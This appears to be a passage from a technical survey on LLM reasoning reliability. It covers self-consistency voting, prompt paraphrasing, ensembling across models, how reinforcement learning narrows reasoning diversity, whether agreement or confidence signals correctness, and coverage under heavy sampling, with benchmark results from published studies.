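| Test set | Original question | One paraphrase | Eight paraphrases |
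|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.3% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| AQuA | 66.9% | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| MATH | 59.0% | 55.0% | 59.5% |
| MMLU mathematics | 52.8% | 48.4% | 55.6% |

Replacing the original with a single paraphrase lowered the score by about four points, but voting over eight paraphrases did slightly better than voting on the original. The gains are small, at most about nine questions per test set, and writing the paraphrases takes extra computation.

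The effect on a single question can be much larger. In one problem, Jenna has 4 roommates, they split a $100 monthly electricity bill equally, and the model must find what each roommate pays in a year. GPT-3.5 was right only 15% of the time, usually dividing the bill by four and answering $300. With a paraphrase in which Jenna "shares an apartment with 4 other people", it divided by five and gave the correct answer, $240, 95% of the time. Models could misread a task with an unusual rule in the same way, although Zhou and colleagues tested only ordinary mathematics.

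A paraphrase can also lose information. One problem is to find how many cupcakes Howie needs if he buys two each for himself, his teacher and 25 classmates. A paraphrase of this problem left out the number two, and accuracy fell from 80% to 25%. On GSM8K, 11.7% of paraphrases raised a question's accuracy by more than 25 points, and 13% lowered it by more than 25 points.

Zhou and colleagues explain that mixing good and bad paraphrases can still help because good ones tend to concentrate the answers on the right one, while bad ones mostly scatter them and so add few votes to any particular wrong answer. They also improved the paraphrases by showing the model examples that had worked well, which raised the GSM8K score to 80.2%. Finding such examples requires questions with known answers, as does comparing wordings of the instruction.

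### Naming different methods

In *Diversity of Thought Improves Reasoning Abilities of LLMs*, Naik, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) varied the solution method directly. They repeatedly asked a model to suggest methods, such as working backwards or using algebra, for solving sample questions, and kept the most common suggestions. They combined these with personas such as "Thinking like Alan Turing" and tested the combinations on fewer than 20 questions. The best three or five combinations became the final prompts. The model answered once per prompt at temperature 0, and a majority vote chose among the answers.

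This table compares the method with ordinary self-consistency for the same number of answers, without worked examples:

| Task and model | Answers per question | One prompt, sampled repeatedly | Different methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 blocks (GPT-4) | 3 | 66.0% | 94.0% |
| Blocksworld, 4 or 5 blocks (GPT-4) | 3 | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| AQuA (GPT-3.5) | 5 | 63.4% | 72.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (GPT-3.5) | 3 | 72.0% | 74.5% |

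Blocksworld, the block-stacking problem that Stechly and colleagues also used, is the closest to an unfamiliar task in these comparisons. The prompt states the rules, and the model has to find its own plan. But Blocksworld is a standard problem in AI research, so GPT-4's training data may have included text about it.

Much of the gain came from better prompts rather than variety. On the harder Blocksworld problems, the plain instruction scored 40.0%, while the best single prompt, which combined the Turing persona with placing the blocks progressively, scored 58.8%. Voting over three prompts raised that score by 10.8 points. Varying the prompts did not lower accuracy per path in this case, because the researchers had selected prompts that each beat the baseline.

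The results also depended on the model. GPT-3.5 solved 6% of the three-block problems and gained nothing from different methods, because it often broke the rules stated in the prompt. On AQuA without worked examples, Llama 2 70B improved only from 31.3% to 32.0%. Naik and colleagues report 97% for GPT-4 on a graph-colouring task, but an outside program picked out correct solutions, so the figure does not measure voting.

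Asking for all the methods in a single response costs less than running several prompts. With GPT-4, this approach scored 82% on the three-block problems and 57% on the harder ones, lower than separate prompts but well above ordinary self-consistency. It may score lower than separate prompts partly because an early mistake can influence later solutions in the same response. On AQuA, the researchers estimated that this happened in about 6% of the cases they examined, where all five solutions gave the same wrong answer.

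*TypedThinker* (2024) reports that prompts naming different types of reasoning produced more varied solutions than sampling at a high temperature, and that some problems could be solved with only one of those types. If a prompt names the wrong type for such a problem, raising the temperature does not help.

### When a second prompt helps

Suppose prompt A gives the right answer 40% of the time and a particular wrong answer, X, the other 60%. Prompt B is also right 40% of the time, but its errors all fall on a different wrong answer, Y. With enough votes, either prompt by itself will choose the wrong answer. If half of the samples come from each prompt, the share of each answer is the average of its two probabilities:

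| Answer | Prompt A | Prompt B | A and B pooled | Weaker B | A and weaker B pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 40% | 40% | 25% | 32.5% |
| Wrong, X | 60% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Wrong, Y | 0% | 60% | 30% | 75% | 37.5% |

When samples are split evenly between two equally good prompts, the right answer leads with an expected 40% of them, against 30% for each of two wrong answers. At a realistic total of 40 samples, a vote using only prompt A is right about 10% of the time, while a vote using 20 samples from each prompt is right about 72% of the time, with ties broken at random.

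If prompt B is right only 25% of the time, its own wrong answer wins the pooled vote. In this example, B has to be right more than 30% of the time for the right answer to lead. But a weak prompt does less harm if its errors are scattered. If B's wrong answers, 75% of its total, were spread thinly over many alternatives, the right answer would still lead X by 32.5% to 30%. This matches Zhou and colleagues' explanation of why bad paraphrases do limited damage.

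Mixing two prompts also fails if they lead the model to the same mistake. Suppose prompts A and B are each right 40% of the time. All of A's errors are the wrong answer X, while a third of B's are X and the rest are Y. X then averages 40% across the two prompts, tying with the right answer, and any more overlap puts it ahead. The overlap would be complete if both prompts led the model to use ordinary base-10 arithmetic on a base-9 problem.

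Average accuracy alone cannot show whether a second prompt will help. A user also needs to know which questions the prompt gets wrong, which requires testing it on some with known answers.

### Mixing different models

The same arithmetic applies to models. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) points out that choosing a model at random and sampling from it is equivalent to sampling from the average of the models' probabilities. The evidence suggests that models trained by different companies share many of their mistakes.

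Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

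Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for these similarities. This makes it harder to choose models to mix, because the accurate models that keep the average high are also the most likely to share errors.

Models can agree more often than chance without reasoning alike, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and a mistake in the answer key would make two correct models appear to share an error. A tempting option still affects a vote the same way, whatever the reason models choose it. These agreement figures come from multiple-choice questions, so models could share fewer errors when a wrong answer can be any number. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and found that the models' departures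 from human ratings were correlated.

Tests of whether mixing different models helps have had conflicting results. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared merging the outputs of several models with merging several outputs from the best one. Using only the best model did 6.6% better on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, and an average of 3.8% better on benchmarks that included MMLU and MATH. They also found that mixing models often lowered the average quality of the outputs. But *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) reports that combining the probabilities that models assign to texts consistently worked better than using the best individual model.

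Neither study used a majority vote. The first used a language model to merge the outputs, and the second did the combining before any answer existed. They therefore don't show how much a vote over different models would gain for the same number of samples. The first result suggests comparing any mixture with repeated samples from the strongest model, not just with a single answer from it.

### How reinforcement learning can narrow the search

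Training affects how varied a model's reasoning paths are before a user chooses any prompt. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model tries each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Suppose 30% of attempts succeed with one method and 1% with another. In a batch of eight attempts, the rarer method has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once, so training mostly strengthens the common one. The model gets better at this problem but may become less likely to try the rare method on another problem that needs it.

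Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models were more accurate on a single attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the share of problems a 32-billion-parameter model solved at least once in 128 samples was about 9 points higher before training than after. In another experiment, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while coverage, the share solved at least once, fell at 256 samples.

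Two of their tests help explain the loss. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of 8 improved coverage slightly, as expected if rare successes matter, but the original model still ended up ahead. Raising the trained model's temperature until its choices were as random as the original's also helped only slightly. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, raised coverage well above the original model's.

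Saha and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning narrows a model's choice of method or only its wording. They compared pairs of models that had both learned from a stronger model's solutions, but only one of which had then undergone reinforcement learning. They gave both models the same 200 partly written solutions and sampled 128 continuations of each. The continuations from the model with reinforcement learning fell into fewer groups with different mathematical content, on average about 2 fewer for Qwen3-8B and 8 fewer for Gemma 3 12B.

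The researchers also trained models to solve mazes, where wording doesn't matter. Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of the mazes without reinforcement learning and 13.0% with it. When the researchers blocked moves into walls, the model solved 62.6% without reinforcement learning and 39.2% with it. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to avoid walls but also made it try fewer of the open routes.

Trying fewer routes did not make the model worse at recovering from mistakes. At dead ends, Qwen3-8B's average probability of turning back rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. In mathematics, four models improved by 4 to 29 points at reaching the right answer despite an irrelevant step that the researchers had inserted. These results don't directly concern unfamiliar tasks, because the models had trained on mazes and mathematics problems. The loss of rare paths could matter more on a task that needs an unusual method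 than it does on these benchmarks.

### Evidence against a general narrowing

Training a model to imitate solutions can narrow its reasoning more than reinforcement learning does. Karouzos and colleagues followed two versions of Olmo 3 through three stages of training. The version that reasons before answering lost 62% of the original model's variety in meaning when it learned to imitate solutions from two other models. It lost another 4% in training on preferred responses, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. The version that answers without a long chain of thought lost 38%, 23% and 5% at the same stages. When the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, it kept 93% of its variety.

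These are averages over 15 tasks, and the effect on a single task can be much larger. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the original variety from the version that answers directly. Karouzos and colleagues also deleted the reasoning before measuring, so their figures describe only the final responses. Saha and colleagues looked at the reasoning itself, and it is quite possible for the range of methods to narrow while the final responses stay about as varied.

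In their temperature study, Wu and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received further reinforcement learning. When they took up to 128 samples at one temperature, the further-trained version stayed ahead, unlike the further-trained models in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3-4B caught up when they used many temperatures, and each model failed on three of the 30 AIME problems. The two studies may differ partly because Qwen3-4B could already write long chains of thought, whereas Yue and colleagues mostly started from models without such training.

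It is unclear whether less variety in a model's responses weakens voting. On algebra problems from MATH, Karouzos and colleagues compared two Olmo models that were both about 49% accurate on a single answer. Voting over 16 answers added 15 points for the model with more varied correct responses and 7 points for the other. The researchers credit that variety, but a vote counts correct answers the same however much their reasoning differs. The first model's wrong answers may also have been more scattered, or the correct answer may have been its most common one on more questions.

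### Training that rewards variety

Several training methods from 2025 and 2026 try to keep the benefits of reinforcement learning without narrowing the range of reasoning paths. Some make the model's choice of individual tokens more random, while others adjust the reward for whole solutions. Saha and colleagues cite a 2025 method that accounts for how often an output occurs in a group of samples, and others that compare solutions by meaning. They describe the results as mixed.

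Rewarding variety can produce different wording instead of different methods. *Rebellious Student* (2026) makes this criticism of measures such as overlapping phrases and the number of distinct outcomes. It instead compares a model with a teacher to find where the model's correct solutions depart from what the teacher would have written. Training then encourages those departures, so the model isn't rewarded for being different and wrong.

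Other methods change where the model tries alternatives during training. The model writes part of a solution, then branches into several continuations. If it branches at a token it is uncertain about, the continuations may only be different phrasings of the same step. In *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026), branching where the continuations differed in meaning worked better than branching at uncertain tokens, which did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning.

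*Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result. Branching at uncertain tokens produced the most variety right after each branch, but the differences did not last through the rest of the solution, and few attempts succeeded. Measuring uncertainty over whole sentences instead gave the highest success rate and kept nearly all of the variety.

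## When the most common answer is wrong

Voting settles on the model's most likely answer. If that answer is wrong, taking more samples makes a correct result less likely, but a user who doesn't know the right answer still sees one answer clearly win the vote.

### Most questions lose, but the average rises

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured the effect of voting on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions separately. Two small models that do not reason by default, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered every question 64 times with a written chain of thought.

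| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, vote over 64 samples | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average if it helps enough on the rest. Suppose a model answers ten four-option questions, with a 20% chance of being right on six of them and a 55% chance on the other four. With one sample per question, its average accuracy is 34%. On the six hard questions, the three wrong options share the remaining 80%, so at least one of them must be more likely than the right answer. With enough votes, accuracy falls from 20% to zero on those six questions and rises from 55% to 100% on the other four, which brings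 the average to 40%.

Bahuguna counts any drop in accuracy as harm, so a question on which accuracy falls from 2% to zero counts the same as one on which it falls by 47 points.

The high shares also reflect how weak these models are on GPQA Diamond. A vote that is right on about 37% of questions is wrong on the other 63%, and nearly all of those count as harmed if even a few of the 64 samples were right. A model whose vote is right on 95% of questions could be harmed on at most about 5%. Llama-3-8B's 27.3% is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the Qwen results are more informative.

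Bahuguna formed the hypothesis on 47 questions and tested it on the other 151. Voting lowered Qwen's accuracy on 60.3% of those 151 questions and left its average unchanged at 31.8%. The rise in Qwen's overall average therefore came entirely from the first 47 questions, which were easier.

Someone who knew the answers could have raised Qwen's accuracy to 48.6% by choosing the best number of samples for each question. This figure is somewhat inflated because Bahuguna used the same samples to make the choice and to score it. A user who doesn't know the answers needs another way to tell which votes to trust.

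### Reasoning makes wrong answers match more often

Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models, but one was unavailable and the other two needed more output than the budget allowed. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, by Asaad Althoubi, makes a cleaner comparison using Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be turned on or off without changing the weights. Any narrowing caused by reinforcement learning is therefore present in both modes. The versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times each.

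The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. For example, if four of six wrong answers are identical and the other two match each other, the index is 14/30, or 0.47.

These are the results for the smaller model. The last two columns give the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right, which is where a vote can easily fail:

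| Benchmark | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Vote at risk, reasoning off | Vote at risk, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 11.4% | 3.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 30.5% | 6.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

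The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, five for each model size. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the main evidence is that all ten are in the same direction. The rise could also reflect selection, because the model gets fewer questions wrong with reasoning, and the ones it still gets wrong may produce matching errors for other reasons. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. Nine comparisons had enough questions, and the index rose in all nine.

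On MATH-500, the smaller model produced 522 different answers without reasoning and 339 with it. On the multiple-choice tests, both versions used every option, but the errors were concentrated on fewer options with reasoning.

Voting helps less when wrong answers match, but reasoning also cut the average share of at-risk questions from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of about 2.7. On GPQA Diamond, the share fell by a factor of only about 1.4 for both model sizes. Voting can still get an at-risk question right, since a correct answer with three of eight votes can win if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

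The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500. Voting over eight samples added 1.1 points for four reasoning models and 3.5 points for four models that answered without reasoning, but the reasoning models had made far fewer errors to begin with, and voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups. When some of the samples were right but fewer than half, voting gave the right answer 6.7% of the time for the smaller Qwen3 with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. This is consistent with voting working less well when samples share the same error, but there were too few such questions to be sure. Voting almost never gave a wrong answer to a question that a model mostly got right.

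### Agreement as a sign of correctness

In their 2022 paper on self-consistency, Wang and colleagues found that on GSM8K, answers with a larger share of the votes were more likely to be right. They suggested that low agreement could indicate that a model's answer is unreliable.

Agreement between reasoning paths is a fairly good sign that an answer is right in open-ended mathematics. One measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has more agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing. In Althoubi's tests, this chance was 92% to 96% for the Qwen3 models on MATH-500, but 61% to 80% across eight models on GPQA Diamond.

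Part of the difference comes from guessing. On a multiple-choice test, a lucky guess looks just like an unlucky one, which limits any signal based on the model's output. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, its accuracy is a, and the chance of a lucky guess is c, then the share of questions it knows is

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on four-option questions, so K is about 18%, and more than half of its right answers would be lucky guesses. Agreement ranked its right answers above its wrong ones 61% of the time. Under these assumptions, no signal could do so more than about 73% of the time.

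Errors that the model repeats every time are a worse problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 random samples are all wrong and have the same meaning. They counted these errors on SciQ (science questions) and TriviaQA (trivia) for Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore fail to expose a growing share of their remaining errors.

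Tan and colleagues then tested error detectors, including one that groups the samples by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. With Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, this detector ranked errors as more suspicious than right answers 88% of the time when the errors varied, but only 46% of the time when they were self-consistent. It did worse than guessing on self-consistent errors because some right answers vary a little, which makes them look more suspicious than an error repeated in every sample. These were short factual questions, and repeated errors may have different causes on tasks that need many steps.

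### High agreement on wrong answers

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from an assignment for graduate computer science students. Each participant ran models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family 50 times per question, on questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. Agreement correlated with correctness in every comparison, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 is a perfect match.

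These are results for GPQA Diamond. The first two rows come from one comparison and the last two from another, on different selections of questions:

| Model and prompt | Results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among those results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, no instruction to reason | 59% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought prompt | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, no instruction to reason | 62% | 36% |
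| GPT-4.1, no instruction to reason | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more often than GPT-4.1 mini's but were no more accurate. Its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time when agreement was high, so high agreement was almost no evidence that the answer was right. The 48% comes from prompts that did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so it may overstate the problem when the most common answer is chosen from several reasoning paths. Chain-of-thought prompting made high agreement a more reliable sign of a correct answer for GPT-4.1 mini, mainly by making the model more accurate.

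The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding reran 48 questions with recorded versions and again found that GPT-4.1 repeated its answers more often than GPT-4.1 mini, although the two were equally accurate. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

The order of the options explains some of the agreement. In a separate test of 48 questions, Ding shuffled the options in two ways and drew 50 samples for each order. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% in the original order to 29% in the shuffled ones, and GPT-4.1's fell from 46% to 39%. The smaller model's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of questions. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there, compared with 25% for an even split. The falls in accuracy are uncertain with so few questions, but the test suggests shuffling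 the options between samples, so that a preference for one position doesn't add votes to the same answer every time.

Newer models showed a similar pattern in a small test. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer in at least eight of ten samples on 88% of 48 GPQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20% of answers with that much agreement were wrong. Ding notes that these models reason internally even when prompted for a direct answer.

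Agreement between models from different companies does not prove that an answer is right either. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 of 46 questions wrong, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, when chance would predict about 5. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made the same error in every sample. The two results are compatible because Tan and colleagues required both models to repeat the error in every sample and used open-ended questions, which allow many more wrong answers.

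The danger also depends on how often a model is right. Bahuguna cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded the questions without changing their meaning, 60% of the errors stayed at least 80% consistent, or about 6 consistent errors per 100 questions. If all 90 right answers were also consistent, a consistent answer would be wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond.

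Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the stored answers, Ding found that stopping once the answers agreed used 60% fewer samples without increasing the error rate. Bahuguna tested a similar rule on Qwen2.5-7B. The rule accepted the leading answer if it had at least 75% of the first eight votes and otherwise took all 64 samples. It used about 40 samples per question on average and scored 36.8%, compared with 36.9% for the full vote. It did not identify the questions where the leading answer was wrong.

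### Can confidence repair the vote?

A model's probabilities might show which reasoning paths should get more weight. Bahuguna first tried averaging the model's uncertainty over every token in a path. The paths had about 600 tokens on average, only one of which was the answer, so this average uncertainty mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

The probability of the answer token may not help identify which path is correct. In Bahuguna's test of Qwen2.5-7B, a path's chosen letter was typically more than 700 million times as probable as the next most likely option, even when the path disagreed with the most common answer. The reasoning has probably settled the choice by the time the model writes the letter, so the letter can be just as probable whether or not the path went wrong early.

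The measure was somewhat informative when Bahuguna pooled all the questions. The chosen letter was at least 22,000 times as probable as the next option in 82% of right samples and 76% of wrong ones. But the difference disappeared when Bahuguna compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The measure could help to separate easy questions from hard ones, but improving a vote requires separating right answers from wrong ones within a single question.

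Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, had already drawn this distinction. They imagine a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and that always reports 95% confidence on the easy questions and 5% on the hard ones. Its confidence is perfectly accurate on average but useless for weighting votes, because all the answers to a question get the same weight.

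Althoubi tested weighted voting more broadly. Six methods each weighted votes by a single signal, such as answer probability or output length, and a seventh combined the signals. The study compared each method with plain voting across eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per question, for a total of 280 comparisons.

At the usual 5% threshold, about 14 of the 280 comparisons would pass by luck if no method worked. Only five passed, and none remained significant after Althoubi applied a standard correction for multiple tests. The weighted and plain votes had the same outcome in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If the plain vote was right in the rest, weighting gained only about 0.2 percentage points overall.

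When Althoubi fitted the combined method to the smaller Qwen3, a high probability for an answer counted in that answer's favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. A rule tuned for one mode could therefore give the wrong paths more weight in the other.

### Why other studies report gains

Taubenfeld and colleagues did improve on plain voting, with a method called CISC (confidence-informed self-consistency). After each path, the model rates its own answer as 0 or 1, and the method records the probability it gives to 1. If cᵢ is this confidence for path i, the weight of its vote is

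wᵢ = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T)

and the answer with the largest total weight wins. T is a separate setting from the sampling temperature. A very large T makes all the weights equal, which is plain voting, while a T near zero gives nearly all the weight to the most confident path.

Suppose three paths answer the apples question with 3, each with a confidence of 0.80, and two answer 9, each with 0.95. The confidences add up to 2.4 for the answer 3 and 1.9 for the answer 9, so the wrong answer still wins. With T set to 0.1, each vote for 9 counts about 4.5 times as much as a vote for 3, and 9 wins with 75% of the weight. This step matters because a model's confidence is often very similar across paths, as Wang and colleagues found when they tried weighted votes in 2022.

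Across nine models and four benchmarks, CISC raised accuracy by about 1.6% with five samples and 1.1% with ten, relative to plain voting. Plain voting needed an average of 18.6 samples to match CISC with ten. When a right and a wrong answer to the same question were paired, the model's confidence was higher for the right one in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing only the most confident path did worse than plain voting, so the number of votes still mattered.

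The gain is real but small, which explains much of the conflict with Althoubi's results. At an accuracy of 80%, a 1% improvement is 0.8 points, or four questions out of 500. Althoubi's largest benchmark, MATH-500, has only 500 questions, so such a gain is easy to miss. Taubenfeld and colleagues could detect it because they pooled about 150,000 results, though their margin of error is probably too narrow, since the same questions appear once for each model. They also tuned T for each model and used models that do not reason by default, whereas half of the models in Althoubi's study were reasoning models.

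Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, got larger gains by discarding paths. Their method, DeepConf, measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are as it writes. One version looks only at the last 2,048 tokens, because a path that starts well can still go wrong near the end. Fu and colleagues tested five reasoning models on GPQA Diamond and four mathematics competitions. These are the averages over 23 combinations of model and benchmark:

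| Method, using 512 paths | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain vote | 83.0% |
| Votes weighted by average confidence | 83.0% |
| Votes weighted by confidence near the end | 83.2% |
| Only the 10% of paths most confident near the end, then a weighted vote | 84.5% |

Weighting alone had almost no effect, as in Althoubi's tests. The gain came from keeping only the top 10% of paths, about 51 of 512. Althoubi did not test this kind of filtering, and eight samples would have been too few, since 10% of eight is less than one path. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested similar methods with 128 paths. These also changed the vote very little unless they kept only the top 10%, and that filter worked less well than it had with 512 paths.

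Filtering can also discard the right answers. Keeping only the 10% of paths with the highest confidence near the end raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 97.0% to 99.9%, but lowered it from 92.9% to 88.9% on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition. With a different measure, based on the least confident stretch of each path, accuracy rose in 12 of 20 settings on the mathematics competitions and fell in eight. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to questions on which the model is confidently wrong. Keeping the top 90% was safer, but improved accuracy by only about 0.2 points on average.

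DeepConf also reduces computation. It can stop generating a path when confidence falls below a threshold, and stop sampling new paths when the remaining votes agree. In one test, it used 84.7% fewer tokens than generating 512 complete paths and was slightly more accurate.

### Votes on unfamiliar tasks

None of these experiments used a task with changed rules. Althoubi calls four of the five benchmarks "out of domain", but only because the confidence signals were fitted on the fifth, MATH-500. These four are public tests, and the models may well have trained on similar questions, or even the same ones.

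Even this modest change of test weakened the signals. Shorter answers were more likely to be right on MATH-500, but length was less informative on the other benchmarks for all eight models. Combining the six signals was no better than using agreement alone on the four benchmarks not used for fitting. A confidence rule tuned on ordinary mathematics is therefore a poor choice for a task with new rules, where the signals could change even more.

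If all eight paths answer the base-9 apples question with 9, no weighting or filtering can produce the right answer, 10, because no path contains it. If only one path uses base 9, its vote must outweigh the other seven, and Bahuguna's results suggest that its confidence may be no higher than theirs.

A model could even be less confident in a correct step than in a wrong one. As with the unlikely-looking texts in Prabhakar and colleagues' ciphers, it may give the correct base-9 step 7 + 5 = 13 a lower probability than the familiar 7 + 5 = 12. A filter based on token probabilities would then tend to discard the paths that follow the new rule. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but this possibility is a good reason not to assume that confidence means the same thing on a task with changed rules.

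Disagreement among the paths is more informative than agreement here. If the paths give several different answers, either most of those answers are wrong or the question is ambiguous, and a user can see this without knowing the right answer. In Bahuguna's test, Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was wrong about 70% of the time when it had less than 75% of the votes, and 47.5% of the time when it had 75% or more.

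To estimate how often high-agreement answers are right on a new task, a user needs some questions from that task with known answers. If the model gives high-agreement answers to only 20 such questions and all of them are right, the true error rate for such answers could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

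## Checking candidate answers instead of counting them

Suppose one reasoning path in 20 answers the apples question in base 9 and the rest use ordinary arithmetic. A vote will almost always return 9. But someone who can recognise the right answer, 10, needs only one path that contains it.

### The chance that at least one answer is right

For a single question, coverage (the chance that at least one of k samples is right) follows from the chance p that any one sample is right. The samples are independent, so the chance that all k are wrong is (1 − p)ᵏ, and

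coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each sample has a probability p of 5% of being right, the chance that all 50 samples are wrong is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so coverage, the chance that at least one is right, is about 92%. On average, only two or three of the 50 answers are right, which may be too few to win a vote.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defines coverage on a benchmark as the average of this formula over all the questions. Putting the average p into the formula instead can give a much higher figure. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard for the model, ten samples would give 96% coverage. The measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

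Researchers usually estimate coverage from a larger set of samples. If C of N samples are right, the chance that k samples drawn from the set include a right one is

1 − (N − C choose k) / (N choose k)

where "N choose k" is the number of ways to pick k items from N. With two right answers among ten samples, the estimate for k = 3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

Variety can help more when a verifier checks the answers than when a vote chooses among them. Suppose method A is right 40% of the time on one question and never on another, while method B is never right on the first and right 5% of the time on the second. Twenty samples from A will almost certainly include a right answer to the first question but never one to the second. Ten samples from each method still include a right answer to the first question 99% of the time, and now include one to the second 40% of the time. The same change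 could make a vote less accurate, because the right answer's expected share drops from 40% to 20% on the first question and is only 2.5% on the second.

Variety adds less when the methods fail on the same questions. Iyengar calculated that mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B on MATH would add about 5 points if the two models failed independently, but it added 1.6.

### Thousands of samples in 2024

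Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured how much coverage grew with up to 10,000 samples per problem. (They are a different group from the Brown and colleagues who introduced GPT-3.) Their tasks included CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and SWE-bench Lite, where a model must fix real issues in software projects.

| Task and model | Coverage with few samples | Coverage with many samples |
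|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, Gemma-2B | 0.02% (1 sample) | 7.1% (10,000) |
| SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 15.9% (1) | 56% (250) |
| MATH, Pythia-160M | 0.27% (1) | 57% (10,000) |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 82.9% (100) | 98.44% (10,000) |

Coverage c often roughly followed the curve log(c) ≈ a · kᵇ, with a and b fitted to the data. But it did not always grow, and every Pythia model scored zero on CodeContests even with 10,000 samples.

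High coverage can also include lucky guesses. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers that even a tiny model like Pythia-160M could hit by chance in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues hand-checked 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems from the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them, so luck does not explain most of that model's success on those problems.

The researchers then tried three ways to choose an answer without knowing which was right: a plain vote, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. On MATH, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage by more than 15 points, but the selection method that improved most only went from 40.50% to 41.41%.

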